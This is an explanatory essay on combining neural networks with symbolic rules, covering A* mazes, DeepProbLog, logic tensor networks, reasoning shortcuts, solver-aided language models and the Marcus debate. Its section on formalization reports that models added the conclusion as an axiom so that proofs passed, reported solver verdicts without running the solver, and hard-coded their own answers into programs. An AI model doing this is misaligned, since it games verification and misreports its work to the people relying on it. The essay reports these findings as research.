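# Must intelligence combine neural networks with symbolic rules, and which part should decide when to switch?

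## Neural networks, symbolic rules and the two questions about combining them

Since the 1950s researchers have built artificial intelligence in two main ways. A neural network, or connectionist system, consists of many simple units and learns the strengths of the connections between them from examples. A symbolic system, or rule-based system, applies explicit rules to discrete symbols. Logic solvers, route planners and ordinary computer programs are symbolic systems. In a hybrid system, which many researchers call neurosymbolic, a neural network and a symbolic system each do part of the work.

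Researchers have argued for decades about whether intelligence needs both neural networks and symbolic rules. Any system with more than one way to tackle a problem raises a separate question of what should decide which method to use and when to stop. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these two questions as one.

### How a neural network computes and learns

Each unit in a neural network receives some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and applies a simple function f to the total. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). One common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. Engineers arrange the units in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs, and "deep learning" means learning with many layers. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021),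 Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute the success of deep networks to the way features in one layer combine into more abstract features in the next. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on such networks.

The weights start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. Training compares each output with the one the designer wanted and measures the error. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, compare the weights to knobs. For each knob, the learning algorithm calculates how much the error would rise or fall if the knob turned by a tiny amount. The list of these changes is the gradient, and the algorithm turns each knob a little in the direction that lowers the error.

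Here is one such step for one unit. Both inputs are 1, the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and the right answer is 1. The unit outputs 0.3, so the squared error is 0.49. The gradient for each weight is −1.4, so raising either weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, each weight goes up by 0.14, to 0.64 and −0.06. The output rises to 0.58 and the error drops to about 0.18. Training a large network repeats this step over millions of examples, and the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights to adjust.

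The network stores what it has learned across its weights, without anyone writing rules into it. It represents each concept as a vector, a long list of numbers. Bengio and his co-authors regard this as the method's main advantage, because similar concepts get similar vectors. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are close together, most of what the network has learned about Tuesday will carry over to Thursday without further training.

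### How a symbolic system works

The classic account of symbol systems comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the 1975 Turing Award lecture by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field. They define a symbol system as a collection of expressions built out of symbols, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can designate something, which means that the system can use the expression to act on that thing or to behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes that the system can carry out, as a computer carries out a program.

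In Cyc, for example, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984, staff set out to write down common sense by hand as rules. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (November 2025) lists some of the entries: every daughter is somebody's child, parents love their children, and people smile when they see someone they love. From these, an inference engine, the program that applies the rules, can derive that seeing your daughter would make you smile. People can trace the steps that led to this conclusion, which nobody had to enter by hand.

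Most problems need more than a single chain of rules. Newell and Simon held that stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, but no known generator produces only winning moves, so a chess program has to search by generating moves and replies and evaluating the resulting positions. There are soon more possibilities than any machine can examine, and the result then depends on the order in which the program tries them. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

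### One maze, two methods

One example problem is to find a route from a start cell to a goal cell on a square grid in which every cell is either free or a wall.

The symbolic way is to run a search algorithm such as A*. For each cell it reaches, A* records g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps still to go. The usual estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest g + h. Suppose the start is at column 2, row 2 and the goal is at column 5, row 4. A step to the right gives g = 1 and h = 4, a total of 5. A step to the left gives g = 1 and h = 6, a total of 7. So A* goes right, but it keeps the left-hand cell on its list and returns to it if walls block the way. Because h never overestimates the true distance, any route A* returns is a shortest one, even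 in kinds of maze the programmer never imagined.

The other way is to train a neural network on many solved mazes. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, generated 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, all with Wilson's algorithm, and solved each with A*. They then trained a network of about 380 million weights to write out the steps A* had taken, followed by the route. On 1,000 new mazes made with the same algorithm, the network produced a correct route 80% of the time. It produced a valid route on 5 of 100 grids with no walls, which A* solves with very little work. On some of these grids, it wrote out search steps until it hit the length limit and never produced a route.

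The network trained on half a million worked examples of A*, but it learned something that resembles A* on Wilson mazes, not A* itself.

Networks can be good at solving mazes. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes two networks with 6.8 million weights each, less than a fiftieth of the size, trained on only 1,000 mazes, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions. At their best, these networks scored 94.2% and 94.5% on 1,000 unseen mazes. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from the point in training when each network did best on those same test mazes. The unseen mazes also came from the same collection as the training mazes, so it remains unclear how either network would do on an empty grid.

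The mazes in that work can have several equally short routes, and the search program that produced the original answers broke ties in a consistent way. An earlier training method added rotated copies of each maze and its answer, which made the tie-breaking inconsistent. One of the networks scored 84.6% without the rotated copies and 11.7% with them. When the researchers recomputed each answer under the original tie-breaking rule, the score rose to 94.5%. It seems that much of what the network had to learn was how one particular search program broke ties.

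A single system can also use both methods. The path planner in *DAA* (2025) uses a trained network to guide an A*-style search towards promising cells. It needed far fewer search steps than plain A*. It found the shortest path more often than the other learned planners, but less often than plain A*.

### What each does well and badly

For a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, the search algorithm A* is clearly the better choice. It solves the maze in a fraction of a second on any computer, and researchers train networks on such mazes mainly because they can check the answers. But A* can't start from a photograph of a hedge maze until something has turned the pixels into free cells and walls. Nobody has managed to write good rules for that step, whereas networks learn it from examples.

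The same trade-off appears well beyond mazes. Symbolic systems reason reliably and people can inspect how they work, but they handle messy situations badly. Rules about human life have exceptions (not everyone loves their children), and large sets of rules are hard to build and slow to search. Neural networks are fast and can handle messy situations. But they also make things up, and they become unreliable outside the range of their training, as the empty grids showed.

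In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) give the example of a network that has learned the function f(x) = x from samples. Its output will be roughly right near the samples, with no guarantee elsewhere. They point out that once someone has recognized the function, it makes more sense to compute it symbolically, which is exact for every x. They grant that approximate reasoning is sometimes more efficient.

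Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, pioneers of deep learning, accept much of this. In 2021 they conceded that their systems needed too much data and adapted less well than people to unfamiliar conditions. They added that deep learning had succeeded mostly at perception and other tasks that take fast, effortless thinking, which psychologists call System 1. They described it as still in its infancy at System 2 tasks, which take a deliberate sequence of steps, but that description is now well out of date.

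### From the 1950s to models that run code

Neither approach is meaningfully older than the other. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how idealised neurons could be connected to carry out logic, so the idea that a network might implement symbols is as old as the field. In 1956 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Frank Rosenblatt was building his perceptron, an early learning network, in the same decade. The symbolic approach dominated for a long time. Newell and Simon proposed that a symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", which they presented as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

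Neural networks returned in the 1980s as a theory of the mind. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, divide this research at about 2010. Until then, researchers mostly built small networks to explore what follows from an idea about cognition. The aim then shifted towards predicting behaviour and brain data. Engineering changed at about the same time. In 2012 a deep network nearly halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognising a thousand kinds of object in photographs. More than a million labelled images, and graphics processors fast enough to train on them, made this possible. Researchers in computer vision soon gave up their hand-built methods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argues for hybrids of networks and symbols, recalls in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that leading figures in deep learning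 then hoped to do away with symbol manipulation altogether.

The argument today centres on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict missing or upcoming words from enormous quantities of text and can then produce text. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Usually, a program checks the final answer, and training then makes correct answers more likely. Palod and colleagues note that this training typically does not directly reward or penalise the steps themselves.

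Tool use means a model writes a request to an outside program, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model is working from. In an early version, the Program-Aided Language model, a language model translated a question into Python, the code computed the answer, and the model put it back into words. By April 2025 OpenAI had released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which could run Python or search the web partway through their written reasoning.

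Such a system contains a neural network and can use any program that can be written in Python. Such systems have not ended the dispute. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, the vast majority said no. But Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". His reason is that, since the 1950s, methods that rely on more computation have repeatedly outperformed methods that rely on human insight.

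### Two separate questions

The two questions are whether an intelligent system must contain a symbolic part and what should control switching between methods. The controller is whatever decides which method handles a problem and when to stop. It may be a fixed rule, which the designer writes and experience does not change, or a learned controller, which makes decisions shaped by training or experience.

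An engineer may side with Sutton and think that networks will need no symbolic part, but that view does not tell her what should decide when her language model uses a tool. Suppose the model has to multiply two long numbers. It can work through the digits in writing, at the risk of a slip, or it can call Python and wait for the result. She could write a fixed rule that sends every multiplication above a certain length to Python. Or she could train the model to choose, using reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that the company used this method to teach those models when to use tools as well as how.

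Even without Python, a developer would still have to decide which system to use for each task. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for developers, said that the company's reasoning models and its ordinary language models suit different tasks and that neither family is better. Both are neural networks, but a developer with access to both has to choose between them for each job.

Even if intelligence requires symbols, a system that combines them with a neural network may not need to switch between the two. The Program-Aided Language model routinely sent its problems through Python. In AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at Go, a network picked out promising moves and a search examined them, so both parts worked on the game together. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, has sorted hybrids into six designs, and only some of them need a way to choose between the parts.

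Many people hold views on both questions, so the two are easily confused. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that hybrids need research on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, so that a "conductor" can oversee the two parts, which today only take turns. His position combines a claim about symbols with a claim about controllers, and either could be right without the other. Comparing a hybrid with a network on its own provides evidence about the claim about symbols. Testing the claim about controllers requires keeping both methods the same and changing only what chooses between them.

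A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates such a comparison. One attempt by its route-finding network takes 1 unit of time, running A* on the full map takes 10, and checking a route for collisions takes almost none. The designer's fixed rule is to try the network first and run A* if the route fails the check. With the success rates from the maze experiment, the network succeeds 80% of the time on familiar layouts, so the average time is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units, against 10 for A* alone. On empty floors it succeeds 5% of the time, so the average is 10.5 units and the robot would do better to skip the network. A learned controller might learn to recognise empty floors and go straight to A*. It could save at most half a unit per route there, so it would have to take less time than that to run and avoid sending familiar layouts to A* by mistake.

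## How neural and symbolic parts are joined

Hybrid systems are usually classified into the six designs that Henry Kautz presented in a 2020 lecture to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The designs differ in which part, neural or symbolic, feeds or contains the other.

### Kautz's six designs

In the loosest design, a network takes symbols as input and produces symbols as output. A language model that translates German into English is one example. The software looks up a vector for each word or piece of a word, the network computes with those vectors, and its last layer turns the result back into words. The system uses no explicit grammar rules, and many people would not call it a hybrid.

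A symbolic solver can also call a network as a subroutine. Scientific American describes the chess program Stockfish as pairing a network with a tree of allowable moves. The search applies the rules of chess and passes each position it needs evaluated to the network, which returns a number for how promising the position looks.

In some systems, a neural network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into symbols with probabilities attached, and a symbolic reasoner works out what follows from them. The programming language DeepProbLog works this way.

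Another option is to train a network on a solver's outputs. The solver supplies only training examples, and the network then runs without it. The maze network that learned from the written steps of A* is one example.

Designers can also build rules into a network's structure. In logic tensor networks, they turn the rules into formulas that measure how well the network's outputs obey them, then train the network to improve that measure. Kautz grouped these networks with tensor product representations, which pack a structured expression into a single vector.

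Finally, a network can send a query to a solver and continue from the answer, as OpenAI's o3 does with Python. Kautz, who thinks the neural part should be in charge, now works on this design. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes the work as giving language models formal reasoning tools.

### DeepProbLog: learning digits from sums

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, an older logic language whose programs contain facts with probabilities and rules without exceptions. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, use a burglar alarm as their example. A burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and calls if she hears it. ProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which Mary calls and gets 0.14.

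In DeepProbLog, some of these probabilities can come from a neural network. A program for adding two handwritten digits needs only two lines. One line uses a network to assign each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the other defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits. The training data consists of pairs of images, with each pair labelled with its correct sum but not with the individual digits.

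Take a pair whose sum is 3. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the network has ruled out every digit except 1 and 2. For the left image it gives 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 2. For the right image it gives 0.3 to 1 and 0.7 to 2. There are two ways to reach 3, and since they can't both be true, their probabilities add:

P(sum is 3) = P(left is 1) × P(right is 2) + P(left is 2) × P(right is 1)

= 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54

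The labelled sum is 3, so this probability should be 1. Training minimises the loss −log P, which is 0.62 here. Raising the left image's probability of being a 1 increases P at a rate of 0.7, and raising its probability of being a 2 increases P at a rate of 0.3. These two probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other, and training shifts probability from 2 to 1. For the right image, the rates are 0.6 for a 2 and 0.4 for a 1, so training shifts probability from 1 to 2, but less strongly.

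The reading "1 and 2" accounts for 0.42 of the 0.54 probability that the sum is 3, or 78%. The gradient therefore updates the network as if someone had labelled the left image "78% likely to be a 1" and the right image "78% likely to be a 2". One step of size 1, applied directly to the raw scores behind the network's probabilities, raises the 0.6 to 0.68 and the 0.7 to 0.73. The probability of the correct sum rises from 0.54 to 0.58.

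In practice the step changes the network's weights. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, write the gradient for a weight θ as

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂P × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ)

where L is the loss and the pᵢ are the network's output probabilities. The logic program supplies ∂P/∂pᵢ, which are the 0.7 and 0.3 of the example. Ordinary network training supplies ∂pᵢ/∂θ. Neither side needs to know how the other works inside.

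This one pair can't establish that the left image is a 1. Training on it only strengthens whichever guess the network already rated more likely, right or wrong. Other pairs have to correct a wrong guess. Two images that sum to 0 must both be zeros, a pair that sums to 1 must then contain a 1, and so on up to 9.

With enough pairs this works well. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain network that sorted pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. After a small change to its program and no further training, it could also add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because errors in single digits accumulate. The plain network could not handle longer numbers. The comparison is a little unfair because DeepProbLog's program already contained the rules of addition, but the language is designed to let people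 supply such rules.

Adding up all the possibilities can take a lot of computation. Two three-digit numbers already allow a million combinations of digits. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the program into a circuit that shares repeated calculations, but the number of steps can still grow exponentially in the worst case. For long sums, *DeepProofLog* (2025) goes column by column, as people do on paper, and keeps a probability for each possible carry, so it doesn't have to list every pair of numbers.

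### Rules as a penalty, and degrees of truth

The calculation that gave 0.54 can also be used to compute a penalty called the semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018. The semantic loss is −log of the total probability that the network gives to readings consistent with the rules and the label, so for the pair of digits it is again 0.62. Training minimises the ordinary error plus μ times the semantic loss, where the designer chooses the weight μ.

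Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that a network trained with the semantic loss answers without using the rules once training is over. This makes it fast and saves memory, but its answer to an unfamiliar input can break a rule. DeepProbLog still uses its rules after training and gives any answer that contradicts them a probability of exactly zero.

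Logic tensor networks also turn rules into something that training can improve, but they use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced them in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016). *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) applied them to tasks including classification, clustering and answering queries. They represent each object as a vector and each predicate, such as "is a cat", as a network that takes the vector and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A truth value of 0.8 means that the statement is largely true, not that it has an 80% chance of being entirely true.

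To combine these values, the designer needs a formula for each logical word. A common choice is 1 − a for "not A", a × b for "A and B", and a + b − a × b for "A or B". If we treat the network's numbers for the two digits as truth values, the statement "left is 1 and right is 2, or left is 2 and right is 1" has the value 0.42 + 0.12 − 0.42 × 0.12, or about 0.49. That is less than 0.54 because the "or" formula subtracts an overlap between two cases that can't both occur. If the designer instead uses the smaller value for "and" and the larger one for "or", the answer is 0.6.

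The wording of a rule can also change its truth value. If A has the value 0.6, then "A and A" has the value 0.36, though the two mean the same thing in ordinary logic. Marconato and colleagues add that for some rules, the outputs with the highest truth value do not satisfy the rule. Logic tensor networks do avoid having to add up every combination, but their training gets stuck in poor solutions more easily.

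Rules about "all" and "some" need formulas as well. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), whose examples concern loan applications, gives the usual one for a rule that should hold for n cases with truth values u₁ to uₙ:

truth of "for all" = 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

Suppose a rule is applied to three cases, with truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. With p = 1 the formula gives the average, 0.7. With p = 2 it gives 0.59, and as p grows the result approaches 0.3, the lowest of the three. Training adjusts the networks to raise the truth of the rules. Because a single exception counts more when p is larger, a larger p concentrates those adjustments on the exceptions.

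### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose someone trains DeepProbLog only on pairs of digits that contain one 1 and one 2. A network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 will get every sum right, so training won't correct it. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut: the system gives accurate answers that obey the rules but uses the wrong concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Here, swapping the two digits leaves the sum unchanged.

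Marconato and colleagues also give a more worrying example. A car has to stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians, the car will still stop every time it should. Suppose an engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would drive on when there are people in the road, because the network labels them as red lights. Even in the original car, the explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would wrongly cite a red light.

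Changing the mechanism doesn't solve this. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) found that shortcuts affect DeepProbLog, systems with fuzzy truth values, and networks trained with the semantic loss. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) showed that, in general, labels on the final answers are not enough to identify the correct concepts. The car could train on every possible combination of lights and pedestrians and still confuse lights with pedestrians.

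More data helps when the rules can distinguish the concepts. With only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every reading but the correct one. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) identified four conditions behind shortcuts, any of which a remedy could target: the training data, the rules, the loss and the range of functions that the network can learn.

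The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, which in the car's case means marking pedestrians and red lights in the images. This takes a lot of work, and in the worst case it requires labels for every combination of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a less laborious version that ties each concept to a few labelled examples, or prototypes, and classifies a new image by its similarity to them. Designers can also add rules that break the symmetry. For example, a rule that a light can't be red and green at once helps the car distinguish red lights from pedestrians, as long as the training images contain the relevant cases.

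Training on a second task with the same concepts can have a similar effect. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on the product of the two digits as well as the sum, and mistakenly state that this leaves only the correct reading for the two training sums above. Swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 leaves both sums and both products unchanged. A third label, for whether the left digit is larger, would rule out the swaps.

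Other remedies need no extra labels. A designer can require that the network's concepts contain enough information to redraw the image, which stops it from merging two digits into one but not from swapping them. If a shortcut can't be removed, training can make the network less confident about the concepts it might be confusing, so that people know which explanations to distrust. The results so far favour labels. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, labelled concepts and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts in simple arithmetic and logic tasks. But when researchers tried four remedies on a driving dataset, including these two, none fully succeeded.

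A shortcut does no harm if an engineer only wants correct answers on the task the system was trained on. It matters when somebody relies on the system's explanations or reuses its concepts for another task, and those are two of the main reasons for building a hybrid.

### Language models that translate for a solver

In DeepProbLog, a person writes the rules. A language model can also write rules from a description in plain English. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built Logic-LM, which works like the Program-Aided Language model, except that the language model translates the problem into a formal language for a solver instead of Python code. For example, in a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the blue book stands to the right of the yellow one. The model writes that each book has a position from 1 to 5 and that blue_book > yellow_book. The solver then looks for positions that satisfy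 all the constraints. If the solver returns an error message, the model can use it to revise its translation.

Pan and colleagues compared this with a model that reasoned step by step in ordinary text. Their results with GPT-4, from before any revision, are now history, but they show where the method helped:

| Test | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4 with Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
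| PrOntoQA (artificial deduction problems) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (deduction in more natural wording) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission questions) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

The solver helped on four of the five tests. The exception was PrOntoQA, where each problem is a simple chain of deductions that GPT-4 could already follow almost perfectly.

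A translation can also run but be wrong. In one case GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote Dan > Eve, so the solver reasoned correctly from a false premise. Error messages don't help with this kind of mistake. After revision, 85.8% of the FOLIO translations ran, up from 79.9%, but the accuracy of those that ran stayed at about 80%.

Newer models can write formal translations with few grammatical errors. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated problems from a revised version of FOLIO for Lean, a program that checks proofs. With up to three revisions, 98% of GPT-5's output and 95% of DeepSeek-R1's passed Lean's checks. Of the answers that passed, 85% of GPT-5's and 87% of DeepSeek-R1's were correct. The translations ran far more often than GPT-4's had, but accuracy rose much less. Eight problems with contradictory premises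 or a wrong answer key account for some of the remaining errors.

Lean checks that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms match the English. When one model wrote the translation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found little sign of it changing the axioms to make a proof succeed. When they fixed the translation first and asked for the proof afterwards, GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 cases over three runs of 303 problems. In 59 of these, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Comparing the axioms from the two stages reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the axioms, but some of its original translations were wrong, which the comparison could not show. In one problem, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading "would make the theorem trivial", and used that reading anyway. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, in that the logic is valid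 but the symbols don't mean what they should.

In the first half of 2026, models still had trouble translating harder material. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on translating a logic textbook. In one part, no model's success rate reached 26%, even with three attempts per item. *Know Your Limits* (2026) looked at legal reasoning and found translations with invented assumptions, such as obligations that weren't in the source text. Even the best model, a version of Claude, wrote faulty solver programs about a quarter of the time. Some models reported a solver's verdict without running the solver, and the real verdict was different. Stronger models have come out since, so the best systems now probably do better than these figures. But a user who can't read the formal version still can't easily tell a good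 translation from a bad one.

### Designs that have to choose

Most of these designs involve no switching. DeepProbLog always sends images through the network and the results through the rules. A network trained on a solver's outputs or with the semantic loss runs alone after training. Logic tensor networks apply the same formulas to every input. Stockfish and AlphaGo use their networks throughout the search, so they only have to decide which moves to examine and when to stop.

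When a network can call a solver, or a system has a second method to fall back on, something has to decide whether to make the call, which solver to use and what to do if the call fails. Logic-LM uses fixed rules for these decisions. Pan and colleagues assigned a solver to each test in advance, and if a translation would not run, the system used GPT-4's step-by-step answer instead.

On the law school questions, only 32.6% of the translations ran, so that rule sent the rest to the fallback. Of the translations that ran, 60% gave the right answer, which accounts for about 20 points of the total score of 43. The other 23 points came from the fallback. On FOLIO, about 16 in every 100 problems had a translation that ran but gave a wrong answer. The fallback missed these because it responds only to errors that stop the solver from running.

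Even a fixed flow of data doesn't guarantee that each part does its own job. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, told three reasoning models to turn scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks into programs, and to leave the solving to those programs. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the model still did at least some of the solving in its written reasoning, and this took up 24% of all the reasoning text. Usually the program then worked out the answer again from scratch, but 9% of the programs that ran included some or all of the model's own answer. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that only printed it were correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that did their own search.

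Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues then replaced the values in each problem with placeholders and gave the real values to the program only when it ran. The model then lacked the numbers it needed to solve the problem itself, which removed 97% of the solving without lowering accuracy.

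## What "must combine" means and which systems count as hybrids

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that hybrids are "likely necessary for progress" in AI, but not sufficient. Marcus has made this case for about thirty years. Whether the claim is true depends on what "necessary" means and which systems count as hybrids.

### Four meanings of "must"

One meaning of "must combine" is that no purely neural system could be intelligent. A single counterexample would refute this. Its defenders need an argument about what networks can't do in principle, because however many networks fail, the next one might succeed. They must also answer McCulloch and Pitts's demonstration that idealised neurons can carry out logic. They could reply that a network can't learn the wiring this requires from examples, or that a network wired this way is really a symbolic system.

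Other people mean that a purely neural system is possible but would take too much data, computing power or energy. To test this, researchers have to compare how much of each a network and a hybrid need to reach the same level of performance. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites a comparison in which the hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy. But its designers had built it for that task, and a fair comparison would include the work of building another hybrid for the next task. This claim can also stop being true as computing gets cheaper.

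"Must" can also mean that a system has to be a hybrid to be trustworthy. Belle and Marcus point out that a network computes probabilities, so it may return an answer that breaks a rule, which is a serious problem in safety-critical work. Artur d'Avila Garcez also cited reliability when he argued for hybrids in December 2025. Judging this claim requires evidence of how often systems make mistakes, especially on unfamiliar inputs, and how many mistakes the job allows. Some jobs need a guarantee, which testing a sample of cases can't provide. Belle and Marcus concede that adding rules to a network's training doesn't provide one either.

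Finally, some people mean that human intelligence has both parts. In 2018 Marcus suggested that the brain's sensory areas do something like deep learning, while areas such as the prefrontal cortex seem to work at a much more abstract level. Experiments on people and brains can test this claim, but even if it is true, a machine might be intelligent without both parts.

The same result can bear differently on each of these claims. Suppose a network without any tools multiplies ten-digit numbers correctly 999 times out of 1,000. That would refute the claim that networks can't multiply. Using the network would still waste energy, since a pocket calculator does the same job with almost none. A bank that needed a million such products a day would get about a thousand wrong ones, so it couldn't rely on the network. And we would learn nothing from the result about how people multiply.

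Belle and Marcus don't separate these claims. The weaknesses of neural networks they list include trouble with structured reasoning, a need for large amounts of data and a lack of guarantees, and each supports a different kind of "must". Their main reason for calling hybrids necessary is that reliable answers about the world require a world model, a representation of what things there are and how they behave, and that hybrids can provide one. But hybrids are necessary for this only if nothing else can provide a world model. Belle and Marcus say it is hard to envision another way to get one unless one believes that larger networks and more data will be enough, which many of their opponents do believe.

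They also conclude from tests of language models that a separate logical solver is "unavoidable". The tests date from 2022 and 2025, and the models tested are now well out of date. Even at the time, the tests could only show that those particular models fell short.

### Where the symbols are

A designer can build a symbolic module into a system, such as the rules of addition in DeepProbLog or the search in AlphaGo. The network can also call an outside symbolic tool, such as Python. Or the network may learn symbol-like structure during training, in which case intelligence might need symbols without needing a hybrid.

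A system with a built-in symbolic module is clearly a hybrid, and so is one that calls an outside symbolic tool, if we count the tool as part of the system. A neural network that learns symbolic structure on its own is not a hybrid, because it has no separate symbolic system.

Symbolic programs can also supply a network's training data. Marcus wrote in his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that most modern models seem to train partly on the output of symbolic rules, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had said so openly. Such training doesn't make a system a hybrid. For instance, the network trained on A*'s written steps solves mazes without calling a symbolic program.

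### Four hard cases

It seems better to call a system a hybrid only if its symbolic part works out some of the answer. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are discrete symbols for words or pieces of words. Ordinary software splits the text into tokens by explicit rules, but this only prepares the input. If that made a system a hybrid, every language model would be one, and there would be no purely neural language models to compare hybrids with. Marcus himself calls GPT-2, an early language model, "a pure LLM". The requirement also excludes the computer arithmetic that every artificial network runs on.

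When a model writes a Python program to multiply two numbers, the interpreter computes the product, so the model and the interpreter together form a hybrid. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Marcus quotes, considers this obvious. Belle and Marcus are more careful and ask in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts "in just the same way" as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, but they "gloss over the point".

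In the puzzle about five books on a shelf, a model with a solver only has to write down the conditions. A model with plain Python also has to supply the method, such as a loop that tries all 120 possible orders and keeps those that fit. The interpreter follows explicit rules in either case, but with plain Python more of the reasoning comes from the network. The two cases can overlap, because a Python program can load a SAT solver.

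Whether a model that calls a logic solver counts as a hybrid depends on what happens in each run, even though such a model looks like the clearest case. Amonkar and colleagues found some programs that only printed an answer the model had already worked out, so the symbolic part did none of the solving in those runs.

A person with a calculator can multiply large numbers quickly and accurately, but nobody concludes that the person's brain contains a calculator, or that people who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads lack intelligence. The person still has to know which numbers to multiply and why. By the same reasoning, a network that does better with Python may be no more capable on its own, and its need for Python doesn't show that it is unintelligent.

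### Marcus on o3 and Grok 4

Marcus took the success of two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, as vindication. Both did better when they could use tools. His main evidence was a chart from the launch of Grok 4 that showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult exam for AI models. In his reading, the gains from more training were levelling off, while tools raised the scores dramatically. He admitted that the units on the chart's horizontal axis were unclear, which makes it hard to tell how fast the gains were shrinking.

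In a Hacker News discussion of the essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called it a surrender, arguing that if giving a language model a Python interpreter was a win for Marcus, then the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. Another replied that the essay's point was that the leaders of the field had long dismissed the need for such tools.

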